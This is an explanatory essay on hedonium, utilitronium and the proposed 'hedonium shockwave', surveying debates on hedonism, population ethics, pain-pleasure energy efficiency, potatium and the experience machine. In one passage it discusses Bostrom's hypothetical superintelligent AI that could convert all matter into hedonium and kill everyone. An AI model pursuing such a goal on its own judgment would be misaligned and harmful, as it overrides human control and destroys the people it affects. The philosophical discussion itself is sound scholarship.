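# Hedonium, acausal trade and the case for and against aiming at maximal value

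## What it means to aim at maximal value

Some philosophers think the goodness of an outcome is roughly the sum of the good things in it minus the bad. If they are right, it seems to follow that the best thing a technologically advanced civilisation could do with all the matter and energy it controls is whatever produces the most value. This idea comes from utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which the right act is the one with the best balance of good over bad consequences. The early utilitarians had legislators in mind, but some of their successors have applied the theory to the far future and to other galaxies, where its results are much stranger.

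Suppose that a civilisation from Earth reaches a distant galaxy with no life in it. It could leave the galaxy empty, settle it with people who live varied lives, or turn its stars and planets into hedonium, which is matter and energy arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a very good future, point out that certain environmentalists, and people who put the prevention of suffering first, might regard any widespread settlement of space as a catastrophe. Others think that a planet of flourishing lives is better than a barren one, and would regard leaving the galaxy empty as a waste. A hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, has a reason to prefer hedonium to both. The choice would come up often, since the accessible universe (the part that a civilisation starting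 from Earth could ever reach) contains about 20 billion galaxies.

### Hedonium, dolorium and utilitronium

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, probably coined the word "hedonium". The wiki entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits him with it and cites his 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* In that essay he proposes to "call" a certain kind of matter hedonium, which suggests that he was naming it, though someone else may have used the word earlier. "Orgasmium", an older name for much the same thing, survives as a synonym on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI.

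Shulman's definition starts from computronium, a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as possible. Hedonium is computronium that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, and dolorium is computronium that yields the most pain per unit of energy. Shulman wanted the two terms for a calculation. If a civilisation spreads through the galaxy and spends even a modest share of its resources on either material, the pleasures and pains of ordinary humans and animals hardly register in the total. The net pleasure in the galaxy is then approximately

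(hedonium produced × H) − (dolorium produced × D),

where H is the number of units of pleasure per joule and D the number of units of pain per joule. Shulman's default assumption is that H equals D. In evolved animals the worst pains may well exceed the best pleasures, because a deadly injury costs an animal more offspring than a single mating gains it, but a designed mind need not inherit that imbalance. On this assumption the total comes out positive as long as the galaxy ends up with more hedonium than dolorium.

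All of this assumes that pleasure and pain come in units, and Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, doubts that the assumption even makes sense. Knutsson asks the reader to imagine a dispute over whether fear or pride is the more energy-efficient emotion. Nobody could settle it without knowing what one unit of fear or pride is, and units of pleasure and pain seem no clearer. One proposal in the literature takes the smallest difference that a subject can notice as the unit. But then an engineer might build a machine that goes through an enormous number of just noticeable differences in pain without suffering especially badly, and some of us would feel that the count didn't measure how much it suffered. The objection is more basic than the question of whether H equals D, because without units there is no sum of pleasure for hedonium to maximise. Anyone who wants to fill a galaxy with hedonium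 therefore needs to explain what the units are.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider public. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers an AI whose final goal is to produce as much pleasure as its resources allow. It would build minds without any faculty that pleasure does not require, perhaps leaving out memory, perception and language. It might simulate the remaining reward circuitry only coarsely, replace frequent computations with a table of stored answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Hedonium might therefore contain very little that we would recognise as a person.

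"Utilitronium" is a more general word than "hedonium". In its narrow sense it means the same thing, but in its broad sense, according to the EA Forum entry, it covers whatever a utilitarian takes to be the ultimate bearer of value, which might be the satisfaction of preferences rather than pleasure. Writers on LessWrong extend the word to any goal, so for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. The AI Alignment Forum's definition adds that if someone's values are complex, no uniform arrangement of matter will satisfy them best. A person who values variety can still want the distant galaxy to contain as much value as possible, but that person's ideal galaxy won't consist of one thing repeated.

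Readers often meet the word "utilitronium" in the work of David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering. Pearce used it, along with "dolorium", in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), but the word was already in use. LessWrong (2010) had an entry for it by June 2010, and the earliest version of that entry mentions earlier comments. Pearce also denies that ordinary digital computers could feel anything. If he is right, Shulman's computing hardware would produce no pleasure, and hedonium would have to be made of something else.

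### What makes a life go well

Whether hedonium is worth making depends first on what wellbeing is. Hedonism, one of philosophers' three main accounts, is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for an individual, and pain the only thing bad in itself (Pummer, 2017). *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) includes in its definition that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains over their lives were equally well off. This would be true even if one of them raised a family and understood physics while the other was a circuit with no memory.

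Objective-list theories hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty benefit a person whether or not they bring pleasure. Most list theorists count pleasure as a good too, as Pummer observes, so they disagree with hedonists about whether it is the only one. A list theorist can therefore agree that a galaxy of hedonium contains something good and still think it lacks almost everything worth having.

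On the third account, preference satisfaction, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Defenders usually count only some wants, such as those a person would have after informed reflection. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, reports strong intuitions for both hedonism and preference satisfaction, but leans towards idealised preferences. It is not obvious what this account recommends for an empty galaxy, since an engineer could fill it with minds that have a few easily satisfied desires, all of them met, and little pleasant experience.

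In everyday life the three accounts usually have the same practical implications. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that most help consists of things like money, education and medical care, which are useful on any account, and that the goods on the objective lists tend to make people happier as well. But they think this agreement is an accident of present circumstances. A civilisation that can design minds from scratch can produce bliss without friendship, or satisfied desire without bliss. A future full of what they call "happiness machines" would be nearly ideal on one account and nearly worthless on another.

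### Adding up lives

Population ethics studies how the wellbeing of many individuals combines into the value of a population, a question that remains even if everyone agrees about wellbeing. On the total view, a population is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. Critical-level views set a positive threshold, add up each individual's wellbeing above it, and subtract any shortfall below it. Variable-value views combine the total with the average, typically so that each extra person adds less value when the population is already large.

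Suppose population A has 100 people with a wellbeing of 2 each, and population B has 25 people with a wellbeing of 6 each. Let the critical level be 1, and let the variable-value view multiply average wellbeing by the square root of the number of people, which is one simple formula among many.

| | Population A | Population B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 100 × 2 = 200 | 25 × 6 = 150 | A |
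| Critical-level view | 100 × (2 − 1) = 100 | 25 × (6 − 1) = 125 | B |
| Variable-value view | 2 × √100 = 20 | 6 × √25 = 30 | B |

The scores depend heavily on the critical level. If it is 3, population A scores −100, which makes it worse than an empty galaxy even though everyone in it has a life worth living.

It isn't clear how many individuals a galaxy of hedonium would contain, and on some theories of value the number matters. Pearce contrasts a few sublimely blissful minds the size of Jupiter with the greatest possible number of tiny pleasures, and regards the best trade-off between quantity and intensity as an open question even for classical utilitarians. A total utilitarian who accepts units of pleasure can answer that only the sum matters, however it is divided, but a critical-level theorist can't. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on a critical-level view, a future of happy but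 very short-lived beings might have negative value, and hedonium could easily consist of such beings.

### Linear and bounded views

The next disagreement is about how value scales with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, give twice the value, without limit, so the twenty-billionth galaxy of flourishing people is worth as much as the first. On a bounded view, total value cannot exceed some fixed amount, so further galaxies eventually add very little.

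Moorhouse and MacAskill define "twice the value" through gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a fifty-fifty gamble between the first and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. People with linear and bounded views can therefore disagree about which risks to take. If the choice is between one flourishing galaxy for certain and a fifty-fifty gamble between nine and extinction, someone with a linear view takes the gamble, since half of nine is four and a half. On a bounded view, *g* galaxies might instead be worth 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1), so that one galaxy is worth 50, nine are worth 90, and no number of galaxies reaches 100. The gamble is then worth 45, and the single galaxy is the better choice.

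Neither view is tied to an account of wellbeing. An objective-list theorist can think that value increases linearly with the amount of friendship and knowledge, and a hedonist can think that the value of pleasure has a ceiling. Linearity makes it worse to use resources badly. If every parcel of matter contributes to the total independently of the others, then some arrangement yields the most value per unit of resources, and putting any parcel to a lesser use is a loss that nothing elsewhere makes up for. This reasoning leads to hedonium only if we also assume that pleasure is what counts.

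### The best outcome and the right act

Moorhouse and MacAskill say explicitly that a moral theory can assign a value to every possible future without recommending that people bring about the best one. For example, someone might believe that an inhabited galaxy would contain more value as hedonium, and also that it would be wrong to kill the inhabitants to make it so. These beliefs are consistent because the first is about which outcome is better and the second is about what anyone may do to the inhabitants.

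Classical utilitarianism by definition requires us to bring about the best outcome we can. In Bostrom's statement of the hedonistic version, an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. From this premise, a duty to convert all accessible matter into hedonium follows quickly, and Pearce, in an essay excerpted as *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), holds that classical utilitarians are committed to it. Without the premise, it follows at most that a universe of hedonium would be best.

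Even a person who accepts the duty might decline to carry it out. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI that could turn everything into hedonium, killing everyone, and is inclined to reserve the Milky Way for humans and other animals. He concedes that someone with this preference doesn't give moral permissibility absolute priority, but thinks the preference is compatible with giving morality great weight. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), shares the preference but doubts Bostrom's defence of it, because by utilitarian standards the pleasure forgone in a single galaxy would dwarf every wrong anyone has committed on Earth.

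### Moral trade and acausal trade

People who disagree about all of this may still be able to make a moral trade, an exchange in which at least one party has moral aims and each party thinks the result better than no deal. In the postings collected as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce suggests such a trade. Classical utilitarians would get a sea of hedonium around the inhabited region of space, and utilitarians who care about preferences, or only about suffering, would accept this because they would lose nothing they value.

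Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who can't affect each other, for instance because they live too far apart for any signal to pass. Each reasons about what the other will do, and does something the other would value, expecting the other to reason similarly and return the favour. The case for doing this depends on whether one agent's choice can be evidence about another's, and whether such evidence is a reason to act.

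If acausal trade does make sense, it changes what agents have reason to produce. A civilisation that doesn't value hedonium might still make some, because distant agents who do value it would then be more likely to make something the civilisation cares about. The same holds for a selfish individual with a spare galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill list failure at acausal trade among the ways an otherwise excellent future could lose much of its value. Even if the decision theory that recommends such trade is correct, later generations might never attempt it or might get it wrong.

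## The proposal to turn the universe into hedonium

Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. On this view, distant galaxies are an enormous unused resource, even for someone who trades with no one, because nearly all the matter in them feels nothing. The proposed hedonium shockwave would use self-copying machines that spread outwards from Earth at close to the speed of light and rebuild the lifeless matter they reach as hedonium.

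*Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, seriously recommends the plan. The poster concedes that the technology may be centuries or millennia away, but thinks so much happiness is at stake that even slightly raising the odds of a shockwave would do more good than almost anything else people could work on. The poster denies that the proposal is a reductio ad absurdum, which would discredit utilitarianism by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, or a Pascal's mugging, in which someone gives in to an outrageous demand because of a tiny chance of a vast reward.

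In its one concession to people who would find this frightening, the post says the probes would convert only unthinking matter and leave alone every solar system that contains life. The inhabitants could be far happier than anyone is now, though less happy than hedonium, and could go on making art. The post calls this a "hedge" in case existence has some meaning beyond the total of happiness.

### How far the probes could get

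The plan relies on von Neumann probes, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing automata. In an essay for *Aeon*, Jay Olson describes an automated spacecraft that finds a suitable world, lands, builds infrastructure and eventually makes copies of itself, which fly on and do the same. He estimates that with a fast enough probe, intelligent life could reach every star we can see at night within 1,000 years of the first launch, fill the Milky Way in less than a million years and fill the Local Group of galaxies in 20 million.

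Crossing from one galaxy to the next works in much the same way. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) assumes that each newly settled galaxy launches a craft towards every other galaxy within some range. The craft don't have to carry human bodies, but they must be able to replicate themselves, as living things do, and fly fast for very long periods. According to *Eternity in six hours*, a study of intergalactic settlement, a probe has to slow down when it arrives, and dust between the galaxies will destroy some of the fleet, so the senders need to launch duplicates. Rockets are very inefficient at such speeds, so a fixed launcher at home is a better way to launch the probes.

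Pearce describes the supposed obligation as sending the probes across our galaxy, then the local cluster, then the local supercluster. Beyond that, Pearce says, the accelerating expansion of the universe seems to make the project infeasible, although theoretical cosmology is in flux. The space between distant galaxies keeps stretching, so a probe sent to a galaxy far enough away will never arrive. But Pearce seems to set the limit too near. Olson expects an expanding civilisation to fill thousands of superclusters eventually, and the accessible universe is much larger than one supercluster.

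How much of the universe a shockwave covers depends heavily on its speed. In the model from *A causal limit to communication*, the edge of the settled region advances at a roughly constant speed on a map that stretches along with space. The region's final radius on this map is therefore proportional to the probes' speed, and the number of galaxies inside is proportional to the cube of that speed. If probes can reach 20 billion galaxies at almost the speed of light, they can reach 2.5 billion at half that speed and 160 million at a fifth of it. A utilitarian who counts every galaxy equally would therefore accept much greater expense for faster probes.

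If the plan is feasible for us, it was presumably feasible for others, who may have had a head start of billions of years. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, estimates how rare the launch of aggressive self-copying probes must have been. The model assumes that probes could begin to appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If more than about one civilisation per million galaxies had released probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have overrun half the universe by now. For probes close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. A shockwave that spared inhabited systems might have left us alive, but it would have converted the stars around us, and they look untouched. So either hardly anyone is able to start a shockwave, or those who are have almost always decided against it. Kipping's result is consistent with both, but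 the second possibility might worry a utilitarian, since it would mean that civilisations older than ours had considered the argument and rejected it.

### The argument and its critics

The case for the shockwave has four premises:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. Pleasure and pain add up across places and beings, so that the value of an outcome is the total of pleasure minus the total of pain.
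3. Physical arrangements differ greatly in how much pleasure they yield per unit of resources, and ordinary matter and ordinary life are far from the best.
4. We ought to bring about as much good as we can.

It follows that we ought to turn as much matter as we can into whatever yields the most pleasure. Because that pleasure lies so far in the future, the argument also depends on how much future pleasure counts. Pearce holds that a utilitarian can't accept any discount rate distinguishable from zero, so bliss in a million years counts as much as bliss tomorrow. Working towards a shockwave then seems mandatory now, if one is technically feasible at all. Pearce presents this as an implication of classical utilitarianism but isn't campaigning for it. Pearce is drawn instead to a future of "gradients of bliss", in which minds are always happy but still feel better or worse as events go well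 or badly.

Most critics attack the claim that pleasure is the only good. According to *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, another EA Forum post, pleasure is a good guide to happy lives only until technology can produce pleasure without a happy life. The same worry is behind Moorhouse and MacAskill's happiness machines. A commenter on the shockwave proposal has a similar objection: they would like to turn a lot of matter into art, culture and diverse conscious beings, so they refuse to hand over 99.9999% of the universe to people who only want hedonium. Negative utilitarians, who think that only reducing suffering matters, reject the half of the premise about pleasure. Pearce explains that, in their view, we have no duties left once suffering is gone.

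Pearce partially explains why the prospect appeals to almost no one. People imagine their own matter becoming utilitronium and feel that whatever enjoyed the bliss would no longer be them. Yet few people complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, even though they lose their sense of self during it. This may well account for some of the resistance to being converted, but not for the objection of the commenter who wants art, because the proposal concerns lifeless matter, which has no self to lose.

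Knutsson's doubts about units count against the claim that pleasure and pain add up. Other critics accept that wellbeing has quantities but reject the total view, which says that the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that, on this view, enough extra people can make up for any loss in the quality of people's lives. A vast population of lives barely worth living would then be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people reject the total view because of it.

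Fewer people dispute the claim about resources. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman supports it by noting that the Sun puts out many times more energy than all life on Earth uses, and that nervous systems use only part of the energy life uses. Very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy, and engineers could then remove whatever didn't contribute to pleasure. If Pearce is right that digital computers can't feel, this wouldn't work, but some other material might still be much better than a brain at producing pleasure. How unequal the arrangements are is a separate question that affects many goods besides pleasure.

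A person could accept everything the hedonist believes about value and still deny that anyone has a duty to maximise it. The commenter who wants art and culture doesn't object to someone else turning their own part of the reachable universe into hedonium, and is open to deals that would make things more blissful without setting back other goals much. On this view, people have something like shares in the universe, which they may use as they like and are not obliged to hand over.

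Pearce's compromise is to leave the inhabited region as it is and turn the matter around it into hedonium, which would still fulfil almost all of the duty to maximize pleasure. Pearce expects that most people who refuse conversion for themselves would mind this no more than people today would mind a rock on the far side of the Moon becoming utilitronium. Pearce admits that the compromise is inelegant in theory, since the inhabited region would also contain more pleasure as hedonium. But if galaxies are roughly alike, sparing the whole Milky Way gives up only one part in 20 billion of the total possible pleasure. A classical utilitarian should therefore agree to spare it if doing so raises the chance that the project goes ahead by more than that proportion.

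### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

A civilisation that spreads through space might produce dolorium as well as hedonium, through cruelty, conflict or error. The value of expansion then depends partly on how much energy each takes to produce. Shulman's assumption that a joule can produce as much pleasure as pain (H = D) rests on an argument from symmetry. If an experience counts only if it is open to conscious reflection and connected to memory and decision-making, then pleasant and painful experiences must meet much the same requirements and need much the same hardware to do so.

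The obvious objection is that pain seems much easier to produce than pleasure. Gwern, a writer who commented on Shulman's essay, points out that stimulating some peripheral nerves is enough to cause horrific pain, while neuroscience suggests that pleasure is hard to induce. Gwern also argues more generally that far more physical states are deadly to an organism than healthy, so there is little reason to expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. If pain goes with disordered states and pleasure with ordered ones, pleasure will always take more energy to create and maintain.

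Shulman replies that these are facts about how animals evolved. An animal can detect damage at a particular spot, such as from heat or severe pressure, and benefits from reacting at once, so pain evolved to have a direct path from the nerves. What is good for an animal is harder to identify, and the path to pleasure is less direct. Similarly, pain goes with disorder in animals because it evolved as a signal that the body was failing. In both cases, pleasure and pain evolved because they steered animals towards reproduction. Hedonium doesn't need to be steered towards anything, so an engineer can set its pleasure to the maximum.

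Gwern then asks whether the minds in question have any contact with the outside world. If a mind has accurate information about the world and is satisfied only when the world is in good order, then satisfying it takes as much energy as putting the world in order. This seems right, but the pleasure of hedonium, as Shulman describes it, need not depend on anything outside it. Many people dislike hedonium for that reason.

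Even if evolution is a poor guide, it doesn't follow that the symmetry holds. Shulman says it seems to hold on evidence such as the choices agents make and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson asks how the choices of existing humans and animals could support it. This is a real difficulty for Shulman, who has just warned that evolved creatures may mislead us about how intense pleasure can be. Knutsson also points out that the comparison leaves out the resources needed to design and build the hardware. Dolorium might be easier to invent than hedonium even if both ran on the same power. Magnus Vinding raises a deeper doubt in a reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation that gives priority to preventing suffering. If we are moved mainly by the wish to be rid of bothersome needs, then perhaps nothing is better than perfect contentment, and the best pleasure is less intense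 than the worst pain.

Suppose we expect an expanding civilisation to use 2% of its energy for hedonium and 0.5% for dolorium. If H equals D, the pleasure outweighs the pain by four to one, and a hedonistic utilitarian should be eager for the civilisation to expand. If a joule produces four times as much pain as pleasure, the two cancel out. If it produces ten times as much, the pain comes to two and a half times the pleasure, and it would be better for the civilisation not to expand. In general, expansion is good on balance only if the expected ratio of hedonium to dolorium is greater than D/H. Shulman thinks that if H equals D, even quite weak benevolence would be enough to make expansion good, as would the selfish hedonism of a few agents who turned themselves into hedonium.

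Someone who gives pain extra moral weight has to multiply D/H by that weight. One reader of Shulman's essay replied that they would care more about D even if H equals D, and so were less interested in preventing human extinction than in preventing torture. None of us has felt pleasure as intense as hedonium's, and Shulman suspects that a person who had felt both extremes would be less inclined to weight pain so heavily.

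It may also be a mistake to estimate the amounts of hedonium and dolorium separately. A commenter who signs as Hedonic Treader argues that they rise and fall together. If powerful factions want hedonium, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to make dolorium. There will be little pleasure or pain if nobody powerful cares about either, because open competition favours those who reproduce fastest over those who spend time enjoying themselves. Another commenter wondered whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. If Hedonic Treader is right, the shockwave's supporters can't assume that their influence only does good, because their demand for hedonium gives any rivals a reason to threaten to make dolorium.

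### Potatium

In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that total pleasure is what matters, and asks what the probes would then build. Trammell argues that if costs are convex, meaning that each further increase in the quality of an experience takes more resources than the one before, the probes would probably create a great many mediocre experiences, rather than the most intense bliss that physics allows, as is usually imagined. To maximize total pleasure, they would move on to new planets before perfecting the ones they had reached. The name "potatium" presumably alludes to Parfit's image of an eternity of muzak and potatoes.

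A small example with invented numbers makes the reasoning easier to follow. Let each settled planet hold one mind, and let *q* be the amount of pleasure in that mind. Settling the planet costs 4 units of resources and producing the pleasure costs *q*², so the total cost per planet is

4 + *q*².

Doubling the pleasure quadruples the second part of the resources needed. Suppose the probes have 10,400 units of resources. The last column of the table gives a rival to the total view: the average pleasure multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of minds.

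| Pleasure per planet | Cost per planet | Planets settled | Total pleasure | Average × log of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,080 | 2,080 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,300 | 2,600 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 520 | 2,080 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 104 | 100 | 1,000 | 46.1 |

The greatest total comes from 1,300 minds with a pleasure of 2 each, even though the probes could have made 100 minds five times as happy. The best level is always the square root of the resources needed to settle a planet. Here settling takes 4 units, and pleasure per unit of resources, *q*/(4 + *q*²), is highest when *q*² equals 4. If settling a planet took only 0.01 units, the best level would be 0.1, which is barely better than nothing. The Repugnant Conclusion usually concerns which of two populations is better, but here engineers would act on it when deciding which population to create.

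The result changes if the universe lasts, or remains usable, for only a finite time. A planet settled late then yields pleasure only briefly, and some planets can't be reached at all. Suppose the probes can reach only 520 planets in time. A pleasure of 2 on each would leave most of the resources unused, and the best option is to raise every planet to 4. If the probes can reach only 100 planets, the best level is 10.

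Both results agree with the claims in Trammell's post that convex costs favour mediocre experiences and that a finite horizon generally pushes quality back up. The example is cruder in that it puts a fixed cap on the number of planets, whereas Trammell's argument relies on diminishing returns to expansion. But gradually rising costs would have a similar effect. If the next planet costs 100 to settle instead of 4, the best level on it rises from 2 to 10. Since the accessible universe is finite, some upward pressure on quality seems likely, but its strength depends on how much the probes can do with each planet they reach.

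The result depends on how the resources required for a pleasure grow with its intensity. If a pleasure of *q* required only *q* units on top of the 4 for settling, then pleasure per unit of resources would keep rising with *q*, and the probes should make each mind as blissful as physics allows. Nobody knows what the actual relationship is. Knutsson treats it as an open question whether optimised hardware would get a larger sum by stacking units of pleasure, which makes an experience more intense, or by placing them side by side, and stresses that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the greatest sum, not intensity for its own sake. Since hedonium is defined by its yield, potatium would be hedonium, which might therefore not be very blissful.

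Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that two experiences can be equally intense while one is bigger than the other, somewhat as one visual field can be wider than another, and that the bigger pleasure then contains more welfare. If so, the probes could increase the size of experiences as well as their intensity and number. If doubling an experience's size doubles the resources it needs, while doubling its intensity quadruples them, the probes might build a few enormous minds that each feel mild pleasure.

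The argument also gives a reason to reconsider how to add up pleasure. *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, a post from the LessWrong community, considers a view that values average happiness multiplied by the logarithm of the population. This view accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, because for any happy population it ranks some larger and drearier one higher. But with fixed resources it need not recommend building the drearier one. In the last column of the table, the 100 happiest minds score highest, and if the probes may choose any level of pleasure, the best plan is seven minds with a pleasure of about 38 each. Changing the rule for adding up pleasure can therefore change the best plan from 1,300 minds with mediocre pleasure to seven with far more each, even if people agree that pleasure is the only good and agree on the resources it requires.

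### How sure one would have to be

Another commenter on the shockwave proposal thinks that turning 99.999% of the accessible universe into hedonium would be quite a bad idea for anyone who isn't extraordinarily confident in their ethics. It isn't immediately obvious why they would need that much confidence. Suppose the only options are hedonium everywhere and varied lives everywhere, and each is worth 1 if the ethics behind it is right and 0 otherwise. Then someone who thinks hedonism is slightly more likely than not to be right should choose hedonium.

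The demand makes more sense if waiting is a third option. This commenter favours a long reflection, a stable and safe period in which humanity would work out what is worth aiming at before doing anything irreversible. Suppose that waiting loses a thousandth of the universe's value, because galaxies move out of reach in the meantime, and that people eventually find the right answer and act on it. Waiting is then worth 0.999 whichever view is right. Starting the shockwave now is worth *p*, the probability that hedonism is right, so it is better only if *p* exceeds 99.9%.

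A supporter of the shockwave might reply that the stakes aren't equal, because if hedonism is true, a universe of hedonium is perhaps a thousand times better than a universe of varied lives would be if the rival view were true. It is far from clear how to compare values across moral theories in this way. But even if we grant the comparison, someone who can wait should do so unless they think hedonism is at least about 50% likely, because waiting would lose only a thousandth of the value at stake. If they had to choose at once, a 0.1% probability that hedonism is true would be enough to justify choosing hedonium.

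A better reply is that reflection might fail. People might never agree, or agree on something false, or lose the chance to act. If the stakes are equal and reflection has only a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, a person who is 70% sure of hedonism does better to go ahead. The commenter's conclusion therefore requires some trust in our descendants' ability to work out ethics, as well as doubt about our own ability.

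The poster's hedge of sparing inhabited systems doesn't remove the need for confidence either. It protects a great deal if value is bounded. But if value is linear and the good things in life are varied, the hedge saves at most a tiny fraction of the value the universe could have contained, and the shockwave destroys the rest.

A third commenter doubts that any of this makes a difference now. The commenter argues that even someone certain that the shockwave is the most important thing in the world should work on prerequisites such as human survival and better spaceflight, because research on hedonium itself can wait until the technology is closer. Pearce similarly holds that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of intelligent bliss.

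## Identical bliss compared with varied lives

Pearce's advice about what to work for now leaves open what a utilitarian should want once a civilisation can build whatever it likes. Suppose such a civilisation has one lifeless galaxy to spare. It could fill the galaxy with Moorhouse and MacAskill's happiness machines, which are in constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow, and which we will assume are identical. Or it could settle the galaxy with beings who learn, make friends, attempt difficult projects and sometimes fail at them. Anyone who accepts the proposal to convert lifeless matter into hedonium should choose the machines.

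A hedonist would think the settlers a waste because they spend most of their energy on faculties that hedonium would leave out. If the machines would produce 1,000 units of pleasure for every unit the settlers would get from the same resources, then to the hedonist the settled galaxy is worth a thousandth of what it could have been, however happy the settlers are by our standards.

Most objective-list theorists count pleasure as a good, so it is less obvious why they should think the machines a waste. Suppose that the settlers' knowledge, friendship and achievements are worth 10 units of pleasure. If we add these goods to the settlers' pleasure, the machines still have far more value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so that a very low score on one of them leaves the whole future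 with little value.

| View | Happiness machines | Varied lives |
|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure counts | 1,000 | 1 |
| Pleasure plus other goods | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Pleasure times other goods | 1,000 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

To justify rejecting the machines, a critic who rejects hedonism therefore also has to show either that the other goods are worth an enormous amount of pleasure or that pleasure isn't worth much without them.

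### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism concerns a single life. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in its tank might feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick assumed that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, although hedonism seems to imply that we should accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this refusal doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for us, because the majority could be wrong. It is evidence for that claim if the claim best explains why so many people refuse.

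Some philosophers think there is a better explanation. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2011) that people refuse to plug in because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. When Weijers later put Nozick's case to 79 people, 84% refused, but about a third of them seem to have ignored its terms. Some worried that the machine would break down, and some cited responsibilities to others, although Nozick had stipulated that everyone else could plug in too.

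Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% wanted to leave if they knew nothing about their real life, 13% if they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50% if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that such answers reveal cognitive biases in people's apparent preference for reality. But Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine is the status quo in these cases, so status quo bias now favours staying in it.

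Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether with a scenario about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Boris must now choose one of them for good, and nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. A small majority thought he should choose the machine. Rowland then gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, and all but eight chose reality for him.

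| Case | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Leaving a machine for an unknown life (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Leaving a machine for prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Leaving a machine for Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Boris, with a much happier life in the machine (Weijers) | about 45% |
| Boris, with equally happy lives (Rowland) | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards Rowland's study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland has a fair reply, since the participants explained their choices and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that a person who is 99% sure of hedonism should still choose reality for Boris. The two lives contain the same pleasure, so even a 1% chance that reality matters is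 enough to make the real life the better choice. Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much.

Together, the surveys suggest that many people value reality but value pleasure a good deal more. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism and thinks it plausible. It resembles the second row of the first table, where the machines came out ahead. Someone who agrees with Nozick about the tank could therefore still have to recommend happiness machines, if the machines are efficient enough. But Nozick's machine gives its user the impression of having friends and a novel to finish, and a happiness machine might have no such impressions. So some people who would plug in might still not want a galaxy of hedonium.

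### The joy of discovery in a pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) comes closer to explaining why bliss by itself might be worth little. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed this was possible but said he would make sure never to take the pills.

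Yudkowsky argues that happiness can be a consequence of what we do, and even a reason for doing it, without being the only reason. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that it is the only consequence we care about, not just the most important consequence of every decision. Yudkowsky also cares about freedom, love and art, though he doesn't think these have value without anyone to experience them. He wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures no one ever saw. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and someone takes joy in it. This is much like the multiplied view in the first table. If joy needs a real discovery to be worth much, a galaxy with a thousand times the joy and no discoveries is not a thousand times better.

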